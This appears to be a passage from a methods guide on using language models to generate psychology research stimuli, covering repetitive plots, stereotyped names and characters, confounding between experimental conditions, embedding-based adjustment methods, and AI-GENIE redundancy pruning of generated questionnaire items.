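Research on training materials for health professionals suggests that this concern is realistic. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of many small studies, reports that experts and students generally found model-written cases plausible. But several of the studies described the cases as generic or stereotypical, and some cases had names that did not match the patient's ethnic background. Zheng, Chandran and Elswick tested a more recent model, ChatGPT-5 Pro, by having three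 psychiatrists rate its vignettes about patients who use chatbots. The ratings were high for relevance and diagnostic detail but lower for safety. The study did not include human-written vignettes for comparison.

Researchers are already using vignettes written by language models in published work. For one experiment in *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, ChatGPT wrote eight vignettes, two each about young men, old men, young women and old women. Each was supposed to contain three symptoms, three activities that might make the person worse and three that might help. The 204 participants then suggested ways for the person to manage their mental health.

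The instructions balanced age and gender, which many hand-written sets don't do. But the researchers gave ChatGPT the vignettes from their previous experiment as examples. New vignettes are most useful for checking whether a result depends on the old ones, and they are less useful for that when they are modelled on the old ones.

### What average ratings leave out

These comparisons measured the average quality of the texts, not how much they differed from each other. A vignette about a nurse who catches a doctor's mistake will probably be rated just as realistic even if many others share its plot. Typical stories may even score higher, because they are easy to believe.

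In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) had GPT-4 write new versions of five tests in which people read about an emotional situation and choose the best response or the most likely emotion. Across five studies, 467 participants took both versions of a test and rated them for clarity, realism and diversity of content. The original and new versions were equally difficult. The diversity ratings of the two versions did not meet the standard for equivalence, but they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

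This is mildly encouraging, though Schlegel and colleagues had revised each prompt until the items included the required emotions and strategies, which guaranteed some variety. To check whether GPT-4 had paraphrased the original scenarios, they also had 434 other people rate the similarity of 3,174 pairs, each containing one original and one generated scenario. Comparing generated scenarios with each other would have shown whether GPT-4 repeated itself.

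It would be better to have each rater judge how alike ten vignettes from one source are, then do the same for other sources. Lechuga and Karle have published their data, so anyone could check, without recruiting new participants, whether GPT-4's 12 bad acts vary less in severity than the human author's.

### Recurring plots

Work on fiction shows more clearly what recurs. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50, the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 he told him to take the second right, and in some others he walked with him. A bakery was a landmark in 16.

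To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story off at successive points, had a model write 20 new continuations from each point, and asked GPT-4 whether each continuation contained a plot element like the one in the original. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of continuations from point $j$ that contain something like segment $i$, the uniqueness of that segment is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j<i} \lambda^j \ln p_{ij}}{\sum_{j<i} \lambda^j}$$

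They set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives more weight to the earlier cut-off points. An event that the model keeps producing from the opening lines alone therefore gets a low score.

They applied the measure to 50 stories from an online forum and 50 summaries of television episodes, and to versions that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. The human-written texts scored much higher. Scoring Llama 3's stories against continuations by GPT-4 raised their scores by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, whereas the human-written texts outscored Llama 3's by more than six points. The two models therefore shared most of their stock events.

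The averages depend heavily on how many segments never recur, because a segment that recurs in one continuation out of 20 scores 3.0, while one that never recurs scores 13.8. The six-point gap therefore does not mean that human stories are several times as original. The models compared are also old by now.

Still, the method would suit vignettes, because it detects similar events regardless of wording. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgements correlated at 0.85 with people's, compared with 0.50 for embeddings. At the prices Xu and colleagues quote, scoring 40 vignettes of four segments each would cost less than $40.

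The Kafka example suggests how recurring plots could damage a study. A psychologist studying how people react when an official refuses to help might ask for stories about encounters with officials and get dozens in which the official helps. Details such as the bakery are probably harmless, but the official's helpfulness is part of what participants would be judging, so the brief has to say that the official refuses.

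Models may also leave out serious conflict. In the stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected, the Israeli characters' opponents were mostly vague, such as masked individuals or a property developer. Characters in both the Israeli and the Palestinian stories usually overcame local tensions with a festival, a shared artwork or stories about their heritage. Vignettes like these would be nearly useless for a study of hostility between groups, because they contain hardly any hostile groups. Rettberg and Wigers also found little new after about ten stories from a country, so reading ten vignettes in a row should be enough to reveal a pattern this strong.

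Stories by newer models still have recognisable plots. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Another model answered questions about each story's plot, characters and treatment of time. A classifier given only these answers, with no information about style, separated human from model-written stories, scoring 93.2% on a measure that gives both kinds equal weight.

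The models' stories tended to have tidy, single-thread plots and to over-explain their themes. Human authors made their main characters' choices more morally ambiguous. On a scale of how rare a story's combination of narrative choices was, human stories averaged 0.71 and the models' stories 0.49. Models wrote five in six stories in the collection, which may by itself make human choices look rare. The human authors were also published fiction writers, unlike most psychologists who write vignettes.

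For moral dilemmas, the lack of ambiguity is the most worrying of these habits. If the text makes one option look clearly right, participants will agree, and the researcher may mistake this agreement for a fact about moral judgement. Over-explained themes can do similar harm. Participants who read a vignette ending with "Anna had to choose between loyalty and honesty" learn which values to weigh, when the study may have been meant to find out which values they think of. The safest approach is to instruct the model not to comment on the events, then delete any comments it still includes.

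The evidence on endings is less consistent. Russell and colleagues describe tidy plots, but Xu and colleagues found that models often rushed to a resolution and left important questions open. A story can fit both descriptions if it ends happily before explaining anything. In many vignettes, researchers can avoid the problem by stopping before the outcome. If participants need to know the outcome, the researcher should choose it, because knowing how a decision turned out often changes how people judge it.

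Russell and colleagues also found patterns specific to each model. GPT-5.4 often used gossip to move the plot along, and events in Claude's stories escalated very little. A study of trust between coworkers might therefore get different results depending on which model wrote the vignettes.

### Names and characters

Names are the easiest repetition to notice. Rettberg and Wigers report that the heroines of the Norwegian stories were usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, although Freya is very rare in Norway today. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 were called "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American titles began with "The Last Train". Other models also repeat names. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes an exploratory study by Brigham that found recurring names, places, occupations and identity stereotypes across five systems. Different models used the same stereotypical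 names in stories about Black experience.

A name can suggest a person's age, class and ethnicity, so if every supervisor in a set of vignettes is called Sarah, those impressions stay constant without the researcher having chosen this. A participant who reads about three different people called Marcus may also confuse them. Researchers can avoid both problems by drawing names at random from official records for the right age group and inserting them after the model has finished writing.

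The rest of the character is harder to replace. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six models to generate about a million descriptions of imaginary Americans. They were meant to simulate survey participants, but a researcher could use similar text to present a job applicant or a neighbour to real people.

A study of model-generated personas started with each person's age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data, and had language models add progressively more detail. One version added facts such as education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists. The next also included politics and leisure interests, and the last was a free description. A model then answered questions as each person would. The simulated presidential votes came closest to the real ones with the census data alone. As the models added detail, the votes moved to the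 left and the imaginary people increasingly preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. With free descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election.

Models gave all the answers, so the results do not show that human readers would see the characters as left-wing. Li and colleagues got a similar pattern when they had other models answer for the same characters, but those models may share the same associations. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right, so the leftward lean isn't inevitable.

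The texts themselves provide more direct evidence. The descriptions became more positive as the models added detail, according to software that scores the sentiment of words. "Love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the free descriptions, while words for hardship were absent. The bad acts in GPT-4's trait sentences were also mild, and the conflicts in the stories were softened, which makes a general preference for pleasant content more plausible. But only the trait sentences had human-written counterparts, and people describing a stranger may also leave out the worst parts.

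In a study of attitudes to people on welfare, such model-written characters would be cheerful and well-connected, with few troubles. Participants might feel more warmly towards them than towards real claimants, or might wonder why the characters need help. If the characters were more cheerful in one condition than in another, that difference would also be a confound. Researchers can avoid much of this by taking each character's income, politics and misfortunes from survey records and asking the model only to put them into sentences.

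## Keeping the generator's style and values from confounding the conditions

A bias that all conditions share, such as a cheerful tone in every character, limits how far a result generalises, while one that differs between conditions distorts the estimated effect. The mild bad acts in GPT-4's trait sentences seem to have been a bias of the second kind, and stereotyped pictures can introduce one too.

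### How large the bias is

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warm email makes a manager seem more competent than a neutral one, and a model writes both kinds. Let $F$ be an incidental feature of the emails, such as length, with an average of $\bar F_1$ in the warm condition and $\bar F_0$ in the neutral one. If each unit of the feature changes participants' ratings by $\beta$ in both conditions, then

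$$\text{bias} = \beta\,(\bar F_1 - \bar F_0)$$

If several features differ, their biases add up.

Suppose the model makes every warm email 30 words longer than its neutral counterpart, and each extra word adds 0.01 points to the rating, perhaps because longer emails look more careful. The bias is then 0.01 × 30, or 0.30 points, whether the researcher uses 40 pairs of emails or 4,000. Even if warmth has no effect, the researcher will tend to find an effect of 0.30 points.

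If the lengths instead differ at random, with a standard deviation of 30 words, the warm email will be longer in some pairs and the neutral one in others. Over 40 pairs, the average difference will typically be about 30/√40, or 4.7 words, which produces an error of about 0.05 points. With 400 pairs, the error falls to about 0.015. Random differences in length also make the effect vary from pair to pair, so an analysis that treats stimuli as a random factor allows for them in its confidence interval. The interval does not reflect a constant difference of 30 words, because that difference does not vary between pairs.

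Homogeneity leads to confounding when a model makes every email warm in the same way. Forty people would do it in different ways, some by adding a compliment and others by sending two friendly lines, so their differences in length would partly cancel out. A model that repeats one method 40 times changes the length in the same way each time, and this consistency narrows the confidence interval.

Adding a second model helps if its style differs from the first's. If it makes warm emails only 10 words longer, pooling equal numbers of pairs from both models reduces the bias to 0.20. The effects estimated from each model's emails will also differ by 0.20, which may alert the researcher to the problem. If both models add 30 words, pooling does not reduce the bias.

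### Texts about social groups

Experiments that compare reactions to different groups of people are especially vulnerable to confounding, because a model that changes the group may also change many other details. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write profiles of individuals. All four tied demographic groups to particular political affiliations, religions or sexual orientations, in proportions that differed from those in the real population. A researcher who used such profiles to study how landlords treat applicants of different ethnicities would also vary the applicants' politics and religion.

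Models may also describe some groups more uniformly than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, such as stories and biographies, about African, Asian, Hispanic or White American men or women. They then compared the embeddings of texts written to the same prompt. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. The gap between women and men was only 0.037 standard deviations. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and described a man who shattered or defied stereotypes.

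The differences between ethnic groups held up with six other ways of computing the embeddings. But all of these relied on encoders, the models that turn text into embeddings, and an encoder trained on stereotyped text might place texts about minorities closer together whatever they say. Two of the researchers raised this possibility themselves and tested GPT-4 without an encoder. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, had it complete sentences such as "Victoria is playing" with a single word or expression. They used 15 names for each of the same eight groups, 50 completions for each name and 18 activities. Their measure was the probability that two random completions differ,

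$$P_d = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of completions that give answer $i$. For sports, this was 0.72 for White names and 0.67 for Black names, about as varied as 3.6 and 3.0 equally common sports.

Across the 18 activities, no group was consistently more uniform. White Americans were more uniform in eight to ten activities, depending on the comparison, and less uniform in most of the rest. When Lee and Lai changed "person" to "individual" in the prompts, only seven of the 72 group differences replicated by their criterion, though 83% were expected to. They concluded that the bias is brittle and that the earlier result may have come from the encoders.

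The seven-in-72 figure probably makes the bias look less robust than it is. Lee and Lai estimated uncertainty by resampling their data 1,000 times, and their confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if each resample were a separate observation. For sports, the ranges for White and Black names overlap heavily (0.64 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.75), yet the reported effect size is 1.31 with an interval of 1.22 to 1.41. With intervals this narrow, ordinary sampling error can look like a failure to replicate. The lack of a consistent direction is better supported. They also found it when they repeated the test with GPT-3.5, so the change of model does not explain the disagreement with the earlier study.

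The two studies can both be right, because a single word has no plot or style. Lee and Lai note that a model may fall back on stereotyped topics when the prompt doesn't set one. Later work has not settled the question. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that five models' self-descriptions tended to be less diverse when they played a Middle Eastern or Hispanic person than when they played people from other ethnic groups. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, still treats text about minority identities as more predictable. Researchers therefore have to measure the diversity of their own texts separately for each group, and can't assume the direction of the difference.

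Suppose 40 profiles of White job applicants tell many different life stories, while most of the 40 profiles of Black applicants are about overcoming prejudice. The study then compares different kinds of life story as well as two racial groups. Even if the stories have no average effect on ratings, the more uniform set effectively contains fewer independent texts, so the estimate for that group is less precise than one would expect from 40 profiles.

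Participants who read several profiles from each group may also notice that one group's profiles are all alike. Lee and colleagues cite psychological research in which seeing a group as more varied reduced stereotyping, prejudice and discrimination. If so, the sameness of the profiles could itself lower the ratings.

### What readers infer from one changed detail

A common solution is to write one profile and change only the name. But readers can draw different conclusions from different names, even when the rest of the text is identical. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if they lead readers to the same beliefs about its background, meaning everything the manipulation is not supposed to change. Researchers showed awareness of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments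 in the paper's review.

In their main experiment, Dafoe and colleagues gave 3,080 Americans a short vignette about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The vignette said either that the country was a democracy or that it was not, and participants said whether they would support using force against it. Participants also answered questions about ten background features, including the country's wealth, religion and location as they had been ten years earlier. The researchers call these placebo tests, because the answers should not differ between conditions if only beliefs about democracy have changed.

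All ten answers differed. Participants who read about a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Roughly the same differences confound real-world research on whether democracies fight each other. Dafoe and colleagues suggest this happens because readers know which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. Researchers can use the same reasoning to predict which inferences participants will make, and test for them.

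They tried three remedies. Telling participants that the situation was general and not about a specific country did little. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength made beliefs about those and closely related features more similar across conditions, but barely changed beliefs about wealth, religion or location. The most effective remedy was to give the difference in political system an accidental cause. Participants read that a gunman had shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived, leaving the democracy in place, or died, after which the army took over. Since luck decided the outcome, participants could infer little about the country's background from its political system, and their beliefs became much more similar across conditions.

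In this case, the main conclusion did not change. In every version, participants were less willing to attack a democracy, and the accidental cause made the effect slightly larger. Such causes can also lead participants to make new inferences. In an experiment on whether subsidised childcare makes people accept a promotion, a lottery for childcare places reduced the differences in belief without removing them. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that participants who won assumed that the firm offered many places.

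Some attributes have no plausible accidental cause, and Dafoe and colleagues could not think of an event that would randomly assign a person's race. In another of their experiments, participants judged a welfare applicant called Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of her quality as a worker reduced many of the differences in what participants believed about the two, but they still drew different conclusions about how poor her childhood had been and whether she would soon have another child.

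A language model can make the problem worse. Its 200-word description of a democracy may state outright that the country is rich, whereas a short hand-written vignette leaves readers to guess this. Imai and Nakamura (2026) warn in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* that models learn which concepts occur together in real text, so an instruction to change one concept may change others too. The researcher should therefore check both the background details in the texts and participants' beliefs about the background.

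These inferences are a bias when the researcher wants to measure the effect of democracy itself. If the question is instead how voters react when a politician calls a country a democracy, whatever they infer from the word is part of the reaction.

### Minimal edits and templates

Matched pairs are easiest to keep equal if both versions come from the same text. For the warm emails, the researcher would start with 40 base emails and have the model change only the sentences that express warmth. Software can then mark every changed word, and a person can check that each change is part of the manipulation.

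The model should produce both versions by the same process. If it turns finished neutral emails into warm ones, the warm emails have been through an extra round of rewriting and may be more polished. It is better to give the model a bare list of facts, such as a missed deadline and a meeting on Friday, and ask for a warm and a neutral email of the same length. If one version has to be written from the other, half of the pairs should start from the warm version and half from the neutral one.

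Some edits can't be minimal. In Imai and Nakamura's example, changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park loves his children" changes the pronoun as well as the title, so the pair can't isolate the effect of the title. The title can change by itself in a sentence with no such pronoun, such as "Mr. Lee met with the team". Choosing a different sentence is often easier than repairing an awkward edit.

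A template goes further by fixing all the text except marked slots. The basic vignette about nuclear weapons was a template with one slot, for the sentence on whether the country was a democracy. Fong and Grimmer used a template with many slots to generate 555,660 texts about protests in Hong Kong, for an experiment that Imai and Nakamura reanalysed. They randomly varied descriptions of American commitments to the city, the protesters' bravery and China's mistreatment of its citizens, among other features. Because each feature varied at random, the texts that mentioned commitments should on average have described as much bravery as the others.

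But half a million texts made from one stock of sentences may be less varied in structure than 40 emails by different people, and the effect may depend on the sentences that stay fixed. So it makes sense to use several templates from different authors or models, with versions of each for every condition. The fixed sentences then can't confound comparisons within a template, and differences in the effect between templates show how much it depends on those sentences.

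### Rating and adjusting for what remains

Even carefully edited texts can differ in tone, so people should rate them before the experiment. Human raters are better than software at judging whether one set is more vivid, formal or believable. They can do this without knowing the hypothesis, who or what wrote the texts, or which texts form a pair. If the manipulation occupies one sentence, the researcher can hide that sentence and have them rate the rest. If the ratings still differ between conditions, the model has changed more than the manipulated sentence.

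The researcher should judge such a difference by the bias it could cause, because a significance test can miss a difference that matters. If the length differences have a standard deviation of 30 words, an average difference of eight words over 40 pairs is not significant. It would still add 0.08 points to the estimate in the example, which may matter if the expected effect is 0.20. Raters should also see the two sets side by side and describe any difference they notice, since the rating scales cover only the features the researcher thought of.

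A regression can adjust for a measured difference between conditions, but the estimated effect becomes less precise as the model's output becomes more uniform on that feature within each condition. Suppose warm emails are 30 words longer on average than neutral ones, with equal numbers of emails in each condition. If lengths within a condition have a standard deviation of 30 words, adjusting for length increases the standard error of the effect by about 12%, other things being equal. With a standard deviation of 10 words, the standard error rises by 80%, and with five words it more than triples. If every neutral email has 100 words and every warm one 130, the regression cannot separate warmth from length.

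Adjustment can also remove part of the effect under study. If an email seems warm partly because the manager took the trouble to write more, then length is part of the manipulation, and holding it constant changes the research question.

### Adjusting with the model's internal representation

A regression can adjust only for measured features. Imai and Nakamura try to adjust for the rest with the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes as it writes a text. These numbers determine the words, so in principle they contain every feature of the text that could affect a reader.

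The researcher needs a model with public weights, but that model does not have to write the texts. The researcher can tell it to repeat an existing text word for word and can record its representation as it does so. Imai and Nakamura used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and took the 4,096 numbers from its last layer at the last token.

Adjusting for all 4,096 numbers would fail, because they also encode whether the text contains the treatment. Texts with the same values would all be treated or all be untreated, leaving nothing to compare. A neural network therefore condenses the representation $R$ into a smaller summary, $f(R)$, called a deconfounder. The network learns to predict participants' responses in each condition but not the condition itself, so the summary should leave out information that is useful only for identifying the treatment.

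Another model then estimates $\pi$, the probability that a text with a given summary contains the treatment. If $T$ is 1 for treated texts and 0 for the others, $Y$ is the response, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the predicted responses with and without the treatment, the estimated effect is the average over all observations of

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 + \frac{T\,(Y-\mu_1)}{\pi} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y-\mu_0)}{1-\pi}$$

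The first two terms give the predicted effect. The others correct it for prediction errors, giving more weight to texts whose condition was unlikely given their other features. The researchers fit the models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so no model predicts responses it was fitted to.

The method assumes that the researcher assigns prompts to participants at random and that the text alone determines whether the treatment is present. The model must also turn the same internal numbers into the same text every time, which usually means setting the temperature to zero. Researchers who sampled their texts at a higher temperature can still meet this condition by having an open model repeat them. The most demanding assumption is separability, which means that the treatment can be changed without changing the other features that affect responses.

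Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 politicians' biographies that Llama 3 had written. They simulated the responses so they knew the true effect, which was between 10 and 20. In the separable case, the treatment was a mention of military service, and the confounds were the biography's sentiment and whether it was about politics and education. In the other case, the treatment and one confound were two topics that shared most of their typical words. The table shows the average bias over 200 simulations.

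| Strength of confounding | Separable: no adjustment | Separable: adjusted | Not separable: no adjustment | Not separable: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.61 | −0.33 | 2.20 | 3.23 |
| Moderate | 7.95 | −1.07 | 4.39 | 6.70 |
| Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 44.0 | 76.3 |

With separable features, the method removed most of the bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 88% to 95% of simulations. Under strong confounding it still failed in practice, because the remaining bias was about as large as the effect and the average interval was 113 points wide. Without separability, the adjusted estimates were worse than the unadjusted ones, and none of the intervals contained the true effect. Many of the estimated probabilities $\pi$ were then close to zero, and a researcher who sees such values should not trust the adjusted estimate.

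They also applied the method to real ratings of 1,246 congressional candidates' biographies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Military service raised ratings by 4.9 points (interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave −4.3 and 45.7, so this estimate is at least more plausible, though nobody knows the true value. The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 5,291 ratings were independent, when the same biographies and voters appear repeatedly.

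The method needs far more texts than most vignette studies have. The smallest simulation used 1,000, and a neural network could hardly learn a useful summary from 40 dilemmas. The method is best suited to studies in which nearly every participant reads a different text.

### Steering the text and adjusting afterwards

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also work inside the model, but they begin by changing what it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as insults. To strengthen one, the researchers add its direction $w$ to the model's internal numbers $a$ at each step:

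$$a' = a + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert\, w$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger push.

An example from Feldman and colleagues shows why steering is not enough. The model responded to a resident who wanted the city council to ban leaf blowers. With no steering towards insults, it supported the ban. With moderate steering, it politely raised objections, and with strong steering, it mocked the resident. The response became more hostile to the proposal as well as more insulting, so a reader could be reacting to either change. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that steering is likely to disturb related features, so they adjust for the rest of the text.

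They label the 20% of texts with the most of the target feature as treated and the 20% with the least as untreated. They keep only source texts that led to responses in both groups, a sensible way to balance the topics. To adjust for other features, they use embeddings from a separate model, but the embeddings also reveal the treatment almost perfectly. They address this with residualisation, predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment and keeping only what is left over. A simpler version drops the dimension along which the embeddings vary most.

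If the remaining difference between the conditions is at most $\delta$, and responses change by at most $L$ for each unit of difference, the bias is at most $2L\delta$. This resembles the formula for the emails, with $L$ in place of $\beta$. The bound also requires that the adjusted embeddings leave some uncertainty about which texts are treated. A researcher can check this requirement but cannot measure $\delta$ directly, because it concerns features that nobody has separated from the treatment.

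In simulations with three language models and a true effect of 5, adjusting for the full embeddings gave an average bias of about 4. Residualisation reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.6, and dropping the main dimension to between 1.0 and 1.2. For features that responded poorly to steering, residualisation gave an average bias of 379 in one of the three models, while dropping the main dimension gave 0.8. Feldman and colleagues left these features out of their main analysis.

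These results do not show that the method removes a confound such as length. When there are only two conditions, the best prediction of a number from the condition is its average in that condition. Suppose one number in the embedding were the length of an email, with averages of 130 words for warm emails and 100 for neutral ones. Subtracting each condition's average from its emails would leave both conditions with a mean of zero, so the adjusted data would no longer show that warm emails are longer. An ordinary linear adjustment for the lengths after subtraction would not change the bias of 0.30. This is consistent with the mathematical bound, which allows a bias of up to 0.60 when $L$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 30.

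The simulations could not reveal this weakness, because Feldman and colleagues generated the responses from the residualised embeddings. No simulated participant could react to the average difference that residualisation had removed. The simulations do show that adjusting for full embeddings is a mistake and that residualisation avoids much of the damage. For now, steering may be useful for producing texts with different amounts of a feature, but a researcher should still have people rate the texts for other differences.

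### When the feature always accompanies the treatment

If every warm email is long and every neutral one short, no analysis can show which difference affected participants. The researcher also needs short warm emails and long neutral ones, and can get them by specifying length in the brief and requesting ten emails for each combination of length and warmth. If the model's short warm emails come out too long, someone can shorten them by hand.

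Other features are harder to separate. An apology usually admits fault, and participants may not regard "I'm sorry you feel that way" as an apology. A researcher who can't write a convincing apology without an admission can only estimate the effect of the two together. Many cues about social groups are similar. A study that changes Emily to Latoya measures how people respond to the name and everything they infer from it, and the paper should describe the result that way.

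## Generating survey items

A questionnaire usually has no conditions to confound, because everyone answers the same items. The main risk is that the items cover only part of the construct, which is what the questionnaire is meant to measure. Most constructs have several parts, or facets. Conscientiousness, one of the Big Five personality traits, includes being organised, responsible, disciplined and prudent. Ten items about tidy desks would measure tidiness well but conscientiousness poorly, because they miss most of these facets.

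Repetition can do more damage in a questionnaire than in a set of vignettes, because the statistic researchers most often use to judge questionnaires rises when items repeat each other.

### Why near-duplicates make a questionnaire look better

That statistic is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, or how strongly people's answers to the items go together. If all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of items, $k$, and the average correlation between them, $\bar r$:

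$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) follow the usual convention that a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7 is acceptable. Alpha rises with the number of items and with their average correlation, and adding a paraphrase of an existing item usually increases both.

Suppose a researcher has four conscientiousness items, one for each facet, and wants to add four more. Items from different facets correlate at 0.3, different items from the same facet at 0.6, and paraphrases of one item at 0.8. The last column of the table shows how closely the total score would follow the trait, defined as the average of four facets that correlate with each other at 0.5.

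| Items | Average correlation | Alpha | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four items, one per facet | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| The same four, plus four paraphrases of one of them | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| The same four, plus one new item per facet | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The paraphrases raise alpha from unacceptable to very good but make the questionnaire a worse measure of conscientiousness, because five of the eight items now cover the same behaviour. A researcher who used alpha alone to choose between the two longer versions would choose the worse one.

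A low alpha is not desirable in itself either. The third version does best because different items about the same facet help cancel out the oddities of each other's wording. The aim is to have several items per facet that do not simply restate each other.

### How AI-GENIE writes and prunes a pool of items

Scale developers traditionally write several times as many items as they need, then use expert review and pilot data to remove the weak ones. AI-GENIE automates much of this before anyone answers a question. Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino (2026) describe the procedure and test it on the Big Five in *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE*.

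A language model first writes the items. Each request names a trait and four facets and asks for two items per facet. The requests continue until the pool has at least 60 items for the trait. A second model then turns each item into an embedding of 1,536 numbers.

AI-GENIE then estimates a network of items. In an ordinary questionnaire analysis, two items correlate if the same people tend to agree with both. AI-GENIE uses the 1,536 numbers in each item's embedding in place of people's responses, so two items correlate if their embeddings have high and low values in the same places. The software keeps the most informative correlations as links between items, and an algorithm looks for groups of densely linked items. Normalised mutual information measures how well these groups match the facets named in the prompts, from 0 for no match to 100 for a perfect match.

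AI-GENIE then removes redundant items. It treats two items as redundant if they are linked to each other and to the same other items. If $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between items $i$ and $j$, and $k_i$ is the total strength of all of item $i$'s links, their overlap (for positive links) is

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + \sum_u a_{iu}\,a_{uj}}{\min(k_i, k_j) + 1 - a_{ij}}$$

Suppose two items have a link of 0.2, and each has links of 0.3 with two other items. If both link to the same two, their overlap is (0.2 + 0.09 + 0.09)/1.6, or 0.24. If they link to different ones, it is 0.2/1.6, or about 0.13. AI-GENIE's cut-off is 0.20, so it would remove one of the items in the first case and keep both in the second. The usual cut-off for human answers is 0.25, but Russell-Lasalandra and her co-authors lowered it because 0.25 missed items with almost identical wording. The procedure keeps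 the item from each redundant set that overlaps least with the rest of the pool, then repeats the search until it finds no more redundant sets. It can catch pairs with few words in common, such as "I enjoy social events with lots of people" and "I thrive in large gatherings".

The last step tests the items' stability. The software simulates 100 new datasets from the embeddings, finds the groups in each, and removes any item that falls in its usual group fewer than 75 times. It removed "I make myself known at parties", which was meant to measure assertiveness but was sometimes grouped with items about friendliness. The software repeats this step too until every remaining item is stable.

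Russell-Lasalandra and her co-authors also gave the resulting scales to a total of 4,964 people in five nationally representative American samples. They report that the scales' internal structure was comparable to that of scales written by experts. This is good evidence that the procedure produces usable groups of items. They note that it does not show whether the scores relate to other measures or to behaviour as they should.

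They also note that the procedure tends towards a simple structure, because items that belong to two facets are often unstable. But some typical behaviour belongs to two facets, such as checking one's work before handing it in, which is both disciplined and responsible. A scale without such items may make the facets look more separate than they are.

Researchers can also apply the pruning steps to items written by people, as Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*. A researcher could therefore run the procedure on a generated set and a human reference set of the same size, and compare how many items it removes from each.

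### Showing the model what it has already written

A pool of 60 items takes about 8 to 15 requests, and the model sees its earlier items only if the prompt includes them. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, measured how much repetition this causes. They generated 100 pools of at least 60 items for every combination of six prompt designs, four OpenAI models, three temperatures and the five traits, for a total of 36,000 pools.

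The basic prompt named only the trait and its facets. An expanded version also asked for creativity and breadth. Three other designs added example items from an existing questionnaire, a persona (an expert in psychological testing), or both. The last design combined the persona and examples with a running list of the items already in the pool and an instruction not to repeat or rephrase them.

When GPT-5.1 generated items with the basic prompt at the lowest temperature, AI-GENIE flagged an average of 41 items per pool as redundant, about 68% of the total. The table gives the average number flagged across all three temperatures.

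| Model | Basic prompt | Persona, examples and list of earlier items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 | 8.0 |

The four designs without the list differed little from the basic prompt, and some produced more redundancy, so asking for breadth was evidently not enough. Raising the temperature didn't help much either, since an overall average of 35.9, with 41 at the lowest setting, implies an average of about 33 at the other two. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino tested the list only in combination with the persona and examples, but these had so little effect without it that the list almost certainly accounts for the improvement.

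The newest model repeated itself most without the list and least with it, so newer models may be better at following an instruction to avoid repetition. In one case, GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.5, the final match between groups and facets was lower with the list (85.8) than with the basic prompt (94.3).

These figures have no human baseline. Nobody knows how many items AI-GENIE would flag if a single psychologist, who would at least remember the earlier items, wrote 60 about extraversion. The figure of 2.3 does show that the cut-off allows 60 different items about one trait. All the pools concerned the Big Five, which are probably well represented in the models' training data. No people answered the items or judged their quality.

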